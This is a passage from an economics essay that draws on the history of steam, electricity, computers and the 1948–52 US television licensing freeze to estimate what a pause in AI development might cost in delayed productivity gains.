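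The boom came in the second half of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in productivity to the use and production of computers. Their revised figures two years later made the role of computers larger still. Between 1991–95 and 1996–2001, the contribution from computers rose by 0.92 points, slightly more than the whole rise in productivity growth. Crafts and Woltjer draw on later estimates that run to 2012. In these, computers and related technology added 0.77 points a year in 1974–95, 1.50 in 1995–2004 and 0.64 in 2004–12, so that after the surge they contributed less than before it. The sum is:

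0.77 × 21 + 1.50 × 9 + 0.64 × 8 = 34.8

That is a gain of about 42 percent in output per worker, half of which had occurred by 1996. Part of the gain reflects how American statisticians measure prices. They adjust for quality, so a computer that is twice as powerful for the same money counts as more output. Crafts estimated that this method raised the contribution of computers by just under 0.2 percentage points a year in the 1980s and early 1990s. Subtracting that amount from every year would reduce the gain to about 31 percent, which is still larger than the gain from steam and took a quarter of the time.

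### The three cases side by side

The length of the productivity lag depends on what counts as a visible rise. The table shows both the first period in which the technology added at least 0.2 percentage points a year to growth and the date by which half of the measured gain had occurred.

| | Steam, Britain | Electricity, United States | Computers, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag counted from | Watt's patent, 1769 | First power stations, 1882 | Microchip, 1959 |
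| Years measured | 1760–1910 | 1899–1941 | 1974–2012 |
| Highest contribution, points a year | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Lag to 0.2 points a year | 61 years | 37 years | 15 years or less |
| Lag to half of the gain | 100 years | 42 years | 37 years |
| Level effect by the last year | 29 percent | 8 percent | 42 percent |

By the first marker, each technology raised productivity much sooner than the one before, as Crafts has long argued. By the second, computers were barely faster than electricity, and no faster if we count from the mainframes that firms were buying earlier in the 1950s. This record can therefore support either the view that AI will raise productivity sooner than past technologies did or the view that it will take decades. The level effects for electricity and computers are also incomplete, because both technologies were still adding to growth when the estimates stop.

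We can apply the level formula to these numbers by assuming a one-year delay to each technology at the starting date in the table and a discount rate 2 percentage points above baseline growth. For steam, the loss is 29 percent × e^(−0.02 × 100), or about 4 percent of one year's output at the time. The loss for electricity is also about 4 percent, because the gain was smaller but came sooner. For computers it is about 20 percent. Discounting removes nearly nine-tenths of the loss for steam but only half of the loss for computers, because steam's lag was longer.

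A delay later in a technology's life can cost more because the remaining gains are closer. From 1919 to 1941, electricity added about another 6 percent to output, half of it within about eight years. A one-year delay in 1919 would have cost about 5 percent of a year's output, more than a one-year delay in 1882, even though part of the gain had already been made.

### What if the technology had come later?

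These calculations take growth accounting at face value, which tends to overstate how much a technology raised growth. Crafts points out that the method measures what a technology contributed after the fact, not how much faster productivity grew because the technology existed. If nobody had built railways, investors would have put at least some of the money into something else, such as canals or factories, and earned a return on that.

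An older method, called social savings, is meant to allow for this. It estimates how much more the same work would have cost with the next best technology. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann used it to estimate that, without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. By a similar calculation, railways in England and Wales saved £9.7 million in 1850, just under 2 percent of Britain's GDP of £523 million.

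Crafts shows that the social saving is roughly the efficiency part of a technology's contribution without the capital part, assuming the capital would have earned just as much elsewhere. On this measure, the level effect falls to about 12 percent for steam, 6 percent for electricity and 18 percent for computers. Crafts expects that many economists would put the truth somewhere between the two methods. The losses from a year's delay would shrink in proportion to the level effect, so for steam and computers they could be less than half the figures above.

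Even social savings measure the difference between having a technology and never getting it. The effect of a delay is a different quantity, and it can't be estimated from one country's record, because each country went through its history only once. Suppose electricity had reached American factories ten years later. Their owners would have been ready to rebuild in the 1930s, when the Depression had cut investment, so a ten-year delay in the technology might have set the economy back fifteen years. Or they might have caught up quickly, since by then labour was expensive and far more young Americans had been to high school. The actual productivity figures for 1899–1941 fit both possibilities equally well.

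## What factories and firms had to change first

Whether an economy could catch up after a delay depends on what firms could do during it. We know a good deal about this for electricity because engineers and factory managers argued about it for decades in their journals and at technical meetings. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reconstructs the change from their accounts.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

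A typical American factory of the early 1880s ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the power from these line shafts to shorter countershafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. More belts ran through holes in the ceilings to reach the floors above, and fire could spread through the same holes. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the power. If the engine or wheel broke down, the whole factory could stop.

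Owners began by replacing the engine with an electric motor and leaving the factory floor unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now get its power from a dam some distance upriver. Factories that needed little power often saved money by switching, since small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. For large factories, steam was still cheaper in the early 1890s.

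During the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft, which engineers called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, probably the first large example, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. Managers could switch off an idle shop, and a breakdown in one no longer stopped the others. Group drive typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal than a steam engine turning the shafts directly. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so even the largest of these savings cut total costs by less than 1 percent. Owners gained more from new factory layouts. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, and it would have been very awkward to reach those wings with belts from a central shaft.

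Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It looked wasteful at first because the separate motors often had five to seven times the total capacity of a shared motor. The machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a shared motor only had to meet their average load, while separate motors had to meet each machine's maximum. But managers could now arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them, cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and the air was cleaner. The US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses in the same building. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more, with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed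 it even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

Unit drive also suited a different kind of building. David and Wright describe single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. The walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support the shafting. Some firms went much further in reorganising production. Devine reports in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that the Ford Motor Company cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 in five years during the early 1920s. Ford did this partly by taking over mines, glassmaking and rail freight, so the gain was not due to electric motors alone.

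The whole sequence took about 40 years. Some engineers wanted a motor on every tool as early as 1895, yet a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. One reason for the delay is that toolmakers kept designing machines to run from a belt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted just 30 percent of their product line to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

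### Why owners kept the old plant

Suppose it costs $90 to make a batch of goods in a factory with line shafts and $80 in a new electric one, and that building either kind of factory adds $15 a batch. Someone starting a business compares $105 with $95 and builds the electric factory. An owner who already has the old kind compares $90 with $95 and keeps it, since the money to build it has already been spent. Only newly built factories then use the better technology. The owner of an old factory can add a few motors, but will miss most of the gain.

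*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) tests this with reports that manufacturers made to the state of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, including 714 cotton mills. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Damron compares changes in the mills that electrified with changes in those that did not, and finds that electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent. In a simpler comparison between mills, those that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

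The reports do not describe how mills arranged their machines, so Damron rules out other explanations to infer that the mills reorganised. Electrified mills didn't run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth, and the extra machines and power per worker explain little of the productivity gain. Reorganisation is a plausible source of the rest, because a 1934 estimate put the cost of moving materials around at over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Some mills may also have got a new manager who brought in electricity and improved other things at the same time, though the mills that electrified first were not already more productive than the others.

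A gain of 10 percent is well below what Crocker's manufacturers reported, perhaps because satisfied customers were the most eager to report. Cotton may also have had less to gain than other industries. Among 1,140 factories in other industries that Damron could trace from 1915 to 1920, electrification raised output per worker by about 25 percent, although that estimate is much less precise.

Like the newcomer in the example, new mills overwhelmingly chose electricity after 1915. Of the 136 that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use it, and three of those had bought an existing factory. Among older mills, those running on water switched more slowly than those running on steam, presumably because a water wheel costs so little to run once it is built.

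### Power, transmission and finance

An owner who was ready to rebuild still needed cheap electricity. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64 percent of their electric motor capacity, which only fairly large firms could afford to do. Ten years later, they bought the power for 57 percent of it. Steam turbines, which became much cheaper per unit of power as they grew larger, overtook steam engines in power stations around 1917. Politics also mattered. David and Wright point out that utilities largely escaped regulation by individual towns, and that investors funded holding companies that ran whole regional networks. Some utilities also helped customers reorganise. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering and installation for free.

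Factories could buy this power only if transmission lines reached them. Damron finds that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometres away were not. Five of the 19 late mills without electricity were in towns where no other mill had it.

The evidence on finance is weaker. In 1915, corporations in North Carolina were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than businesses with a single owner. The difference falls to 9 points among firms in the same industry, and to 3 points once Damron controls for the amount of capital invested. Damron concludes that a shortage of capital probably kept some firms from electrifying, and Southern banks and capital markets were underdeveloped. But we would see the same figures if electricity was more profitable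 in large factories, which could spread the fixed cost of wiring and motors over more output.

### The investment that statistics miss

Firms that bought computers also had to retrain staff and rewrite procedures. This work is an investment because the benefits last for years, but national accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary running cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this distorts measured productivity. In the early years, employees spend time building skills and procedures that don't count as output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, those skills and procedures help produce output but don't count as capital, so measured productivity growth is too high. A graph of the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

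The size of the error in any year is:

measured growth − true growth = θ × g − θ × (i − k)

Here θ is unmeasured investment as a share of output (with that investment included), g is measured growth in total factor productivity, i is the growth of unmeasured investment and k is the growth of ordinary capital. Suppose θ is 5 percent, g is 1 percent, i is 20 percent and k is 3 percent. The error is 0.05 − 0.85 = −0.8 percentage points, so productivity is really growing by 1.8 percent a year. If unmeasured investment later stops growing and nothing else changes, measured productivity growth is 0.2 points too high. The error therefore depends on both the size and the growth rate of unmeasured investment.

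Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent above the official level if hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software had been counted. If so, decades after firms began buying computers, the later overstatement of growth in official statistics had still not offset the earlier understatement.

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, apply the method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They estimate how much each dollar of software, research or organisational capital adds to a company's market value. If a dollar of software adds more than a dollar, they attribute the excess to unmeasured investment that accompanied the software. They find that official figures understated US productivity growth by up to 1.4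 percentage points a year because of software, or 1.6 points with research and organisational capital included. The understatement was much smaller in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that firms there relied on software made by American companies and were reluctant to spend much on reorganising.

I would treat the exact numbers with caution, because the method assumes that stock prices reflect what firms are really worth. Monopoly profits or investors' over-optimism would therefore also be counted as hidden investment. Where the estimate for a country was implausibly low, Bounfour and colleagues replaced it with the average for all five countries, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the contrast between countries is a useful warning that firms can buy a technology without doing much of the work needed to benefit from it.

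The J-curve also makes it harder to judge a pause while it is happening. If firms used the time to reorganise, measured productivity might fall while they prepared to catch up.

### A model of sowing before reaping

The economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg built a growth model around this kind of work. In their model, a new general purpose technology is useless until people have developed enough of the complementary inputs that producers need. Some workers leave production to develop these inputs, while the rest keep using the old technology. Output dips and recovers only after the economy has enough inputs to switch to the new technology.

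In a simplified version of the model, output is λ × n × L, where λ is the quality of the technology, n is the number of components and L is the number of workers in production. The old technology has λ = 1 and 100 components. The new one has λ = 2, so it matches the old one once it has 50 components. If a tenth of all workers develop five components a year, output is 10 percent lower for ten years. Then the economy switches to the new technology, and output grows by 10 percent in the following year. In the full model, the number of people developing components depends on how profitable that work is. Part of the dip would disappear if the statistics counted the new components as investment, which is the point of the J-curve.

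Now suppose researchers are due to improve the new technology to λ = 4 after five years, and the components developed so far also work with the improved version. The economy has 25 components by then, which is just enough, so it switches in year 5 instead of year 10. Output then rises from an index of 100 to 120 in a year.

Next, suppose a pause postpones the improvement to year 6. If work on components has continued, there are now 30, and output jumps to 120, where it would have been without the pause. The total loss is about a tenth of one year's output. If work on components stopped as well, there are still only 25 in year 6, and the economy runs a year behind until there are no more useful components to develop.

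Catching up completely depends on components carrying over from one version to the next. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, each new technology needs a new set of components. If that were also true of each new version, people could work hard throughout the pause and still end it a year behind.

### Which complements could advance during a pause

Besides equipment, skills and reorganisation, the complements Paul David (2000) lists in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* include property law, regulation and new habits of mind. He thinks the full set typically takes decades to put in place. We can see how much a pause would interrupt by asking whether each complement needs the technology at all and, if so, whether the existing version is enough.

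Firms mostly make progress on training, data and reorganisation by using the existing version of a technology. Manufacturers with experience of group drive learned to do without countershafts and to shorten their line shafts, often to 30 or 50 feet in machine shops. This brought them closer to unit drive without a better motor. Firms could learn from existing AI models in the same way during a pause in training new ones. David warns that people exploring a new technology spend a lot on approaches that fail, so some of this effort would be wasted, but that happens without a pause too.

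Power supply and buildings can advance without anyone using the technology. Old factories also wear out in the meantime, gradually removing the main reason not to rebuild. Even schooling helped with electrification, although schools were not teaching skills specific to electrified work. American high schools had expanded in the decades before the 1920s, and David and Wright argue that their graduates suited the new factories well. A pause could still slow these complements, because investors have to expect enough demand. Large turbines, for example, only made sense for utilities whose sales were growing quickly.

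Firms cannot develop other complements until the next version of the technology arrives. Until 1885, electric motors usually had less than one horsepower, so practice with them could not have taught anyone to run a large factory on electricity. Firms could not build machines around the cheap alternating-current motor until Westinghouse began selling it in 1892. A pause delays such work by the full length of the pause, and firms can catch up only by doing the work faster afterwards.

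The relative importance of these complements changes as a technology matures. If engineers had stopped improving electrical equipment for five years in 1895, large turbines would probably have come later, and so would the cheap power that many factories were waiting for. A similar halt in 1920 would have done much less harm, because good motors, turbines and regional networks already existed and factories spent the next decade rebuilding around them. Stopping that rebuilding would have done far more harm than stopping improvements to the equipment.

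### Would firms keep investing?

Catch-up also requires firms to keep building complements during the pause, and some would have less reason to. Suppose a reorganisation costs $100 million and yields savings for four years, at $15 million a year with the current version of a technology and $45 million a year with the next. If the next version is one year away, the firm saves $150 million and goes ahead. If a pause extends the wait to three years, the firm saves $90 million, which is less than the reorganisation costs, so it puts the project off.

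On the other hand, a stable technology can be easier to build around. Suppose a reorganisation costs $100 million and saves $60 million a year until the next version of the technology makes it obsolete. If that version is one year away, the firm would lose $40 million by reorganising now, so it sensibly waits. If it is three years away, the firm would save $180 million, which is $80 million more than the cost, and should start at once.

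The history of the alternating-current motor hints that users can adapt to a technology's limits. The motor was cheap and needed little attention, but engineers had no practical way to vary its speed. In the early 1900s manufacturers moved towards special-purpose machines that ran at nearly constant speeds, so the limitation mattered less. Devine can't tell whether the motors encouraged this specialisation or became more useful because of it, so the example doesn't show that a standstill speeds up adoption.

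Both effects would probably operate in a pause, and I know of no good evidence on which would be larger. But they affect catch-up differently. A pause encourages projects that the next version will make obsolete and discourages projects that would still have been useful later. The projects it encourages raise output during the pause, which offsets some of its cost, but they leave little to build on afterwards.

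This problem is smaller if firms know when the pause will end. In the first example, the firm could wait two years, reorganise a year before the new version arrived, and save the full $150 million. If it didn't know the end date, it might not start reorganising until the new version was on sale.

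## Regions and countries that adopted early or late

We can't observe how the same country would have grown if it had adopted electricity later, but we can compare places within a country that got electricity years apart. If the late places eventually caught up, that would suggest that a delay does no lasting harm. The comparison is fairest where an accident of geography, such as the slope of a river, determined which places got electricity first. Otherwise, the early places may already have been richer or better run.

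### Factories near cheap hydropower

Early power stations couldn't send electricity far, and falling water produced it much more cheaply than coal did. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses these two facts to measure the effect of cheap electricity on American factories between 1890 and 1940. Its data cover 142 industries in 134 urban areas, which in most years made up between a third and half of American manufacturing. The paper counts a county as close to hydropower if a sizeable plant stood within 70 kilometres of its centre in 1912. Even in 1947, manufacturers farther away paid about 1 cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference equal to half the average price.

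Counties with good rivers might have prospered for other reasons, so Fiszbein and colleagues also compare industries within each county. Flour milling, for example, already used a lot of power in 1890, before factories had electricity. Suppose output per worker in flour milling later rises by 25 percent near hydropower and 20 percent elsewhere, a gap of 5 points. Suppose also that in an industry that needs little power, it rises by 12 percent near hydropower and 10 percent elsewhere, a gap of 2 points. The researchers would attribute the 3-point difference between these gaps to cheap electricity.

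In 1880, the real data showed no such difference. By 1900, being near hydropower had raised output per worker by about 4 percent in industries with high power needs, compared with industries with low needs. (The comparison is between the 75th and 25th percentiles.) The advantage grew to about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940.

The factories that gained also changed how they worked within about ten years of getting electricity. They used more capital per worker, replaced some craftsmen with less skilled production workers, and later divided the work among more occupations. Economic historians had thought changes of this kind took decades.

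Fiszbein and colleagues also find the long lag when they ignore location and compare only industries. Industries with high power needs then show no clear gain until 1930, about 20 to 30 years later than in the comparison that uses location. Factories with cheap power gained quickly, but most factories were in places without it, so the national average changed little.

### Was reorganisation really the obstacle?

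Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to electrification was expensive or unavailable power, not the need to reorganise. They mention a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, where the river bank was too steep for the water to drive machinery directly. In 1894 the owners installed electric motors, reportedly at least six times as powerful as any General Electric had built. Inventors were also working on complements by then, and about a tenth of manufacturing patents mentioned electricity by 1895.

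There is good evidence that some factories adapted quickly, but it doesn't rule out slow reorganisation as a cause of the national lag. The comparison leaves out any gain that all industries shared equally. A better layout could help a factory with light machines as much as a flour mill, and the productivity surge of the 1920s reached nearly every branch of manufacturing. The advantage of being near hydropower didn't grow in that decade, so the surge came mostly from something the comparison leaves out, and reorganisation is an obvious candidate.

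The size of the gain is also puzzling. By 1920, hydropower had raised electricity use in energy-intensive industries by only about 10 percent relative to other industries, roughly as much as it raised output per worker. Energy was at most a few percent of production costs, so 10 percent more electricity could hardly have produced 10 percent more output by itself. Factories near hydropower may have reorganised more thoroughly, or the location may have had other advantages. Part of the gain may also have been profit. Output per worker rose fastest where firms were large, and Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that these firms raised their profit margins when energy became cheaper, which would increase output measured in dollars even if workers made no more goods.

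In the cotton mills Damron studied, only a full conversion to electricity brought much of a gain. This suggests that cheap power probably determined when converting and reorganising a mill was worth the cost, and that the conversion itself then raised productivity.

As with steam, firms that are waiting for a better or cheaper version of a technology can make little use of a pause. Many American factory owners were waiting for long-distance transmission, which was an improvement in the core technology. Firms today might be waiting for AI that costs less to run, which engineers could still provide during a pause in training, or for AI that makes fewer mistakes, which may need new models. The quick response near hydropower is more encouraging for catch-up, because it suggests that firms can adapt within about ten years once the technology suits them, rather than the 40 years that the whole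 sequence took nationally.

### A 20-year head start in Switzerland

American factories still didn't have equal access to cheap power in 1947, so they can't tell us whether latecomers catch up once access is equal. Switzerland is a better test. It had to import its coal, which was expensive, and relied on its rivers instead. By 1900 it produced more electricity per person than any other country, as Brey (2020) writes in *Why is Switzerland so rich?*

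In the early years of Swiss electrification, people had to use electricity close to where they generated it. The longest Swiss transmission line was 35 kilometres in 1901, but 135 kilometres by 1908. The share of firms with access to electricity rose from 5 percent in 1895 to 43 percent in 1911 and 94 percent in 1937. Some districts therefore had a head start of about 20 years before the others caught up in access.

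Brey (2021), in *The Long-run Gains from the Early Adoption of Electricity*, follows 178 districts up to the present. Companies may have built power plants where the economy was already doing well, so Brey uses a survey in which government engineers mapped more than 1,000 possible sites without considering whether a plant would be profitable. The best sites were on steep, rocky rivers that had previously had little economic use. Districts with many of these sites were no more industrial in 1880 than districts with few.

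Early access to electricity had a lasting effect on manufacturing employment and incomes. Brey compares districts whose early generating capacity differed by one standard deviation, or 0.05 kilowatts per person. By 1900, the share of workers in manufacturing was 2.7 percentage points higher in the district with more capacity. The gap was 3.3 points in 2011, and average incomes were about 4 percent higher in 2010. Yet by 1929 the district's factories no longer used more electricity per worker, although that estimate is imprecise.

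Brey argues that new industries led people to invest in education and invention. The Swiss army tested its recruits at 19, and between 1880 and 1910 the share of top marks rose by 4.7 percentage points more in the district with more early electricity. The largest improvement was in mathematics. Since 1980, such districts have registered 28 percent more patents per person.

Brey's main example is Gampel, a village that had 421 inhabitants in 1880. The chemical company Lonza started there in 1897, making calcium carbide with electricity from its own plant. The village council set up the first secondary school in the area. Lonza also trained Paul Müller, who had dropped out of school with bad grades and later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the insecticide DDT. The factory in Gampel closed in 1964, but in 2008 nearly 5 percent of the village's workforce were still scientists or technical professionals.

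The average district had only 0.02 kilowatts of electricity per person by 1900. On Brey's estimate, this made it about 1.6 percent richer in 2010 than a district with no early electricity, or less than 0.1 percent of income for each year of a 20-year head start. Saying that a 20-year delay permanently lowers a country's income by 4 percent therefore overstates the effect even for a typical district.

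We also can't add up the districts' gains to get a national figure. If Lonza hadn't gone to Gampel, it might have built its factory somewhere else in Switzerland, and the country would have lost little. But farmers everywhere could buy the fertiliser Lonza later made, and a comparison between districts leaves out gains that all of them share. Brey acknowledges that the estimates leave out both the jobs other districts lost and the benefits that spread to them.

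People moving to the early districts don't seem to explain the lasting gap. Brey finds no clear effect on population between 1880 and 1900, and only some extra growth over the next 20 years. *Sparking Knowledge* (2025), the Norwegian School of Economics' summary of the study's published version, also reports no evidence that population concentration was the cause. This doesn't rule out a transfer of industry between districts, because companies can choose a different location even if workers stay put. Still, the Swiss evidence leaves open the possibility that a delay everywhere would do lasting harm, because schools and inventors would respond to the new industries later. Whether the country would eventually recover depends on whether the benefits of early learning level off or keep compounding.

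### How early electricity moved people in rural America

In the United States, people clearly did move. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) studies rural counties from 1930 to 2000. Fewer than 10 percent of American farms had electricity in 1930, and nearly all had it by 1960. More than 600 large power plants opened between those years. Their owners chose sites mainly for fuel, cooling water and demand from cities, so which farms got electricity first was partly a matter of luck.

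Lewis and Severnini compare counties that gained most of their access to electricity in the 1930s with similar counties that gained it in the 1940s and 1950s. The two groups had developed in much the same way before 1930. By 1990, housing and land in the early counties were worth 10 to 12 percent more than in the later ones. By 2000, four decades after nearly every farm had electricity, the early counties had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs.

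Early-adopting counties near cities became suburbs. House prices rose, farmland shrank, and the population became whiter and better educated. In remote counties that adopted early, farm revenue per worker was 15 percent higher in 2000, which seems to have benefited shops and builders.

The suburbs show how a lasting gap can arise without much loss to the country. Many places around a city would have made equally good suburbs. Early electricity drew families and builders to some of them, and the houses and roads they built attracted more people. Suppose two similar counties would each have had 10,000 people, but one gets electricity first and ends up with 10,700 while the other ends up with 9,300. The early county is 15 percent larger, but the total is still 20,000. If both had got electricity ten years late, there might have been no gap.

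They would still have spent those ten years without electricity. From the rise in land prices, Lewis and Severnini estimate that a typical farm household would have given up 24 percent of its annual income to have electricity. About 60 percent of the benefit came from better living conditions at home rather than higher farm output. A washing machine alone saved about nine hours a week. GDP leaves out most gains of this kind, so the GDP lost by delaying AI could also understate what people would go without.

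### Britain's late start

Comparisons between countries make it harder to isolate the effect of early or late adoption, because countries differ in more ways than neighbouring counties do. But they more closely resemble the choice a government would face over pausing advanced AI.

Britain fell behind the United States in electrification partly because its electricity industry began with many small local suppliers. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright see this catch-up as a latecomer's advantage, since British firms could install well-developed equipment without repeating the Americans' mistakes. Japan similarly spent less time relying on steam power, and from the mid-1920s its factories electrified almost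 in step with American ones.

Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War. Within that period, it grew faster while the electricity grid was spreading. But American growth was 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s and about 2 percent a year from 1929 to 1937. If the American gains came evenly through the 1920s, manufacturing productivity rose by about 52 percent between 1924 and 1937 in the United States and by about 28 percent in Britain.

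Britain therefore caught up in its use of electricity but not in the resulting gains. David and Wright attribute much of the difference to complements. American factories had high-school graduates who suited them well, while Britain's old apprenticeships were declining and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them. American firms also had long experience of coping with high wages. Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so the shortfall doesn't measure the economic cost of late electrification.

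A country that pauses AI by itself might have the same latecomer's advantage, because it could see which uses of new models succeed abroad and start with those. In a worldwide pause, firms could still learn from each other about existing models, but no country would be discovering uses for newer ones that others could copy.

### Late arrival and light use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) compares many more countries, building on a method that Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published in 2010. If we plot the number of telephone lines relative to GDP over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape, but some start later and some run lower. A later start means a longer adoption lag. Comin and Mestieri interpret a lower curve as less intensive use, which might reflect taxes, poor roads or other barriers specific to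 a technology.

A study of 25 major technologies in 139 countries over the past two centuries found an average adoption lag of 42 years. Once a technology had arrived, non-Western countries used it about half as intensively as Western ones, after adjusting for differences in income.

Adoption lags in poor countries have moved closer to those in rich ones. Comin (2016) points out that mobile phones and the internet reached poor countries within a few years of reaching rich ones. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology is wider for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the differences in lags and intensity account for about three-quarters of that increase. Lags caused much of the divergence in the nineteenth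 century, and intensity caused the divergence in the twentieth.

The model also clarifies when a delay leaves a permanent gap. Each technology improves at a rate γ per year, and a country with an adoption lag of D years always uses versions that are D years old. Leaving aside a further effect from having fewer versions in use, which fades with time, its productivity in that technology is lower by

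1 − e^(−γD)

If the technology improves by 1 percent a year, a country with the average lag of 42 years is about 34 percent less productive in using it for as long as the lag lasts.

If one country refuses all new AI models for a year and then buys the latest ones, its lag rises to one year and then drops back to zero. If the whole world instead stops improving AI for a year, the best available models are a year behind where they would have been, and no country can catch up by buying better ones. That gap closes only if research later speeds up or the technology eventually reaches a limit.

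Intensity of use also matters for an AI pause, because a country that used existing models more intensively might gain more than one that got each new model a little sooner. But Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why poor countries use technologies less intensively, so their work doesn't show how easily a government could change this. They also don't show that the date of invention is unimportant, because they compare countries that could all draw on the same inventions.

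### One country pausing or all of them

A country that paused alone might lose AI companies, researchers and investment to countries that carried on. As with the American suburbs, they might stay away after the original reason for moving had gone. In the earlier example, AI eventually raises output by 20 percent, so a one-year delay costs 20 percent of one year's output. If the pause also permanently drove away businesses that produce 3 percent of the country's output, the accumulated loss would exceed the cost of the delay itself after seven years. Most of this would not be a loss for the world as a whole, since the businesses would be producing elsewhere.

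If every country paused, businesses would have much less reason to move, so the lasting gaps between early and late places probably overstate this part of the cost. But comparing places can't detect losses that all of them share. If all Swiss districts had got electricity ten years later, none would have fallen behind the others, and Brey's method would have found no effect of the delay. The size of the gap between places is therefore not a good estimate of what a worldwide pause would cost.

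AI also differs from early electricity because it can be supplied over long distances. A Swiss factory owner in 1895 couldn't buy power from the other end of the country, but a firm today can use a model that runs on another continent. If a country stopped training new models but let its firms use foreign ones, its AI developers would lose business, but most other firms would lose little. The Swiss evidence suggests this access could be very valuable, because the manufacturing jobs that early electricity brought in the long run were mainly in chemicals and textiles, which used electricity, and only a small share were in generating it. A ban on foreign models would be much more harmful, because it would also hold back the industries that might develop around AI.

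How much a pause by one country would slow everyone else depends on the country. A Swiss district was too small to affect progress in electrical engineering, so the rest of the world lost nothing if the district waited. The United States develops many of the leading AI models, so if it stopped, progress would probably slow everywhere until developers in other countries made up the difference. American firms would then have fewer improved models to buy from abroad. The United States could therefore both lose businesses to other countries and, like everyone else, get better AI later.

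## Technologies that regulators held back

Many Americans waited for television, and later for mobile phones, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which decides who may use which radio frequencies, had not licensed anyone to provide them. These delays came from regulation, unlike the wait for electricity in Swiss districts and on American farms that power lines hadn't reached. The FCC's delays are among the closest precedents for a deliberate pause in AI, but they resemble a freeze on use more than a halt in training, because engineers could go on improving the technology while new customers waited.

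### The television freeze of 1948–1952

In 1945 the FCC published a table of the television channels that each large American city could use. By 1948 stations in different cities were interfering with each other, and on 30 September the FCC stopped issuing permits for new ones (Webbink, *The Impact of UHF Promotion*). The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952, reprinted in *Broadcasting*) explains that new evidence had cast doubt on the table's engineering and that every new licence would have made the table harder to change.

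The 37 stations on the air kept broadcasting, and another 86 that had permits could still open. *Time* reported that 303 further applications would have to wait. Most of the permit holders had opened by mid-1950, so the number of stations stopped growing for only about two years. Cities without a permit waited longer. Station records in *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2023) show that Birmingham, Alabama, got its first broadcast in July 1949, and Mobile, in the same state, in January 1953.

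The mid-year figures come from the Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*:

| Year | Commercial stations | Households with a television |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 69 | 0.9 million |
| 1950 | 104 | 3.9 million |
| 1951 | 107 | 10.3 million |
| 1952 | 108 | 15.3 million |
| 1953 | 198 | 20.4 million |
| 1954 | 402 | 26.0 million |
| 1955 | 458 | 30.7 million |

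Between 1950 and 1952, the number of households with a television almost quadrupled, even though hardly any new stations opened. People in cities that already had television kept buying sets, much as firms could keep adopting existing AI models during a pause in training.

In the two years after the freeze, the number of stations almost quadrupled. Television Digest (1952), a trade weekly, reported booming sales of sets in Denver and Portland, which got the first new stations. But adoption did not speed up nationally. The country gained about 5 million television households a year both just before and just after the freeze ended, because sales in newly served cities made up for slowing sales in cities that already had stations.

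### How a few months became three and a half years

When the freeze began, the FCC's chairman, Wayne Coy, expected it to last "three to nine months", but it lasted 42. Long describes how this happened in *Television Network Development*. The FCC proposed a new channel plan in July 1949 and planned to settle it that September. Broadcasters objected that the plan spread stations too thinly across small towns. It also put many of them on ultra-high frequencies (UHF), which almost no television set could receive.

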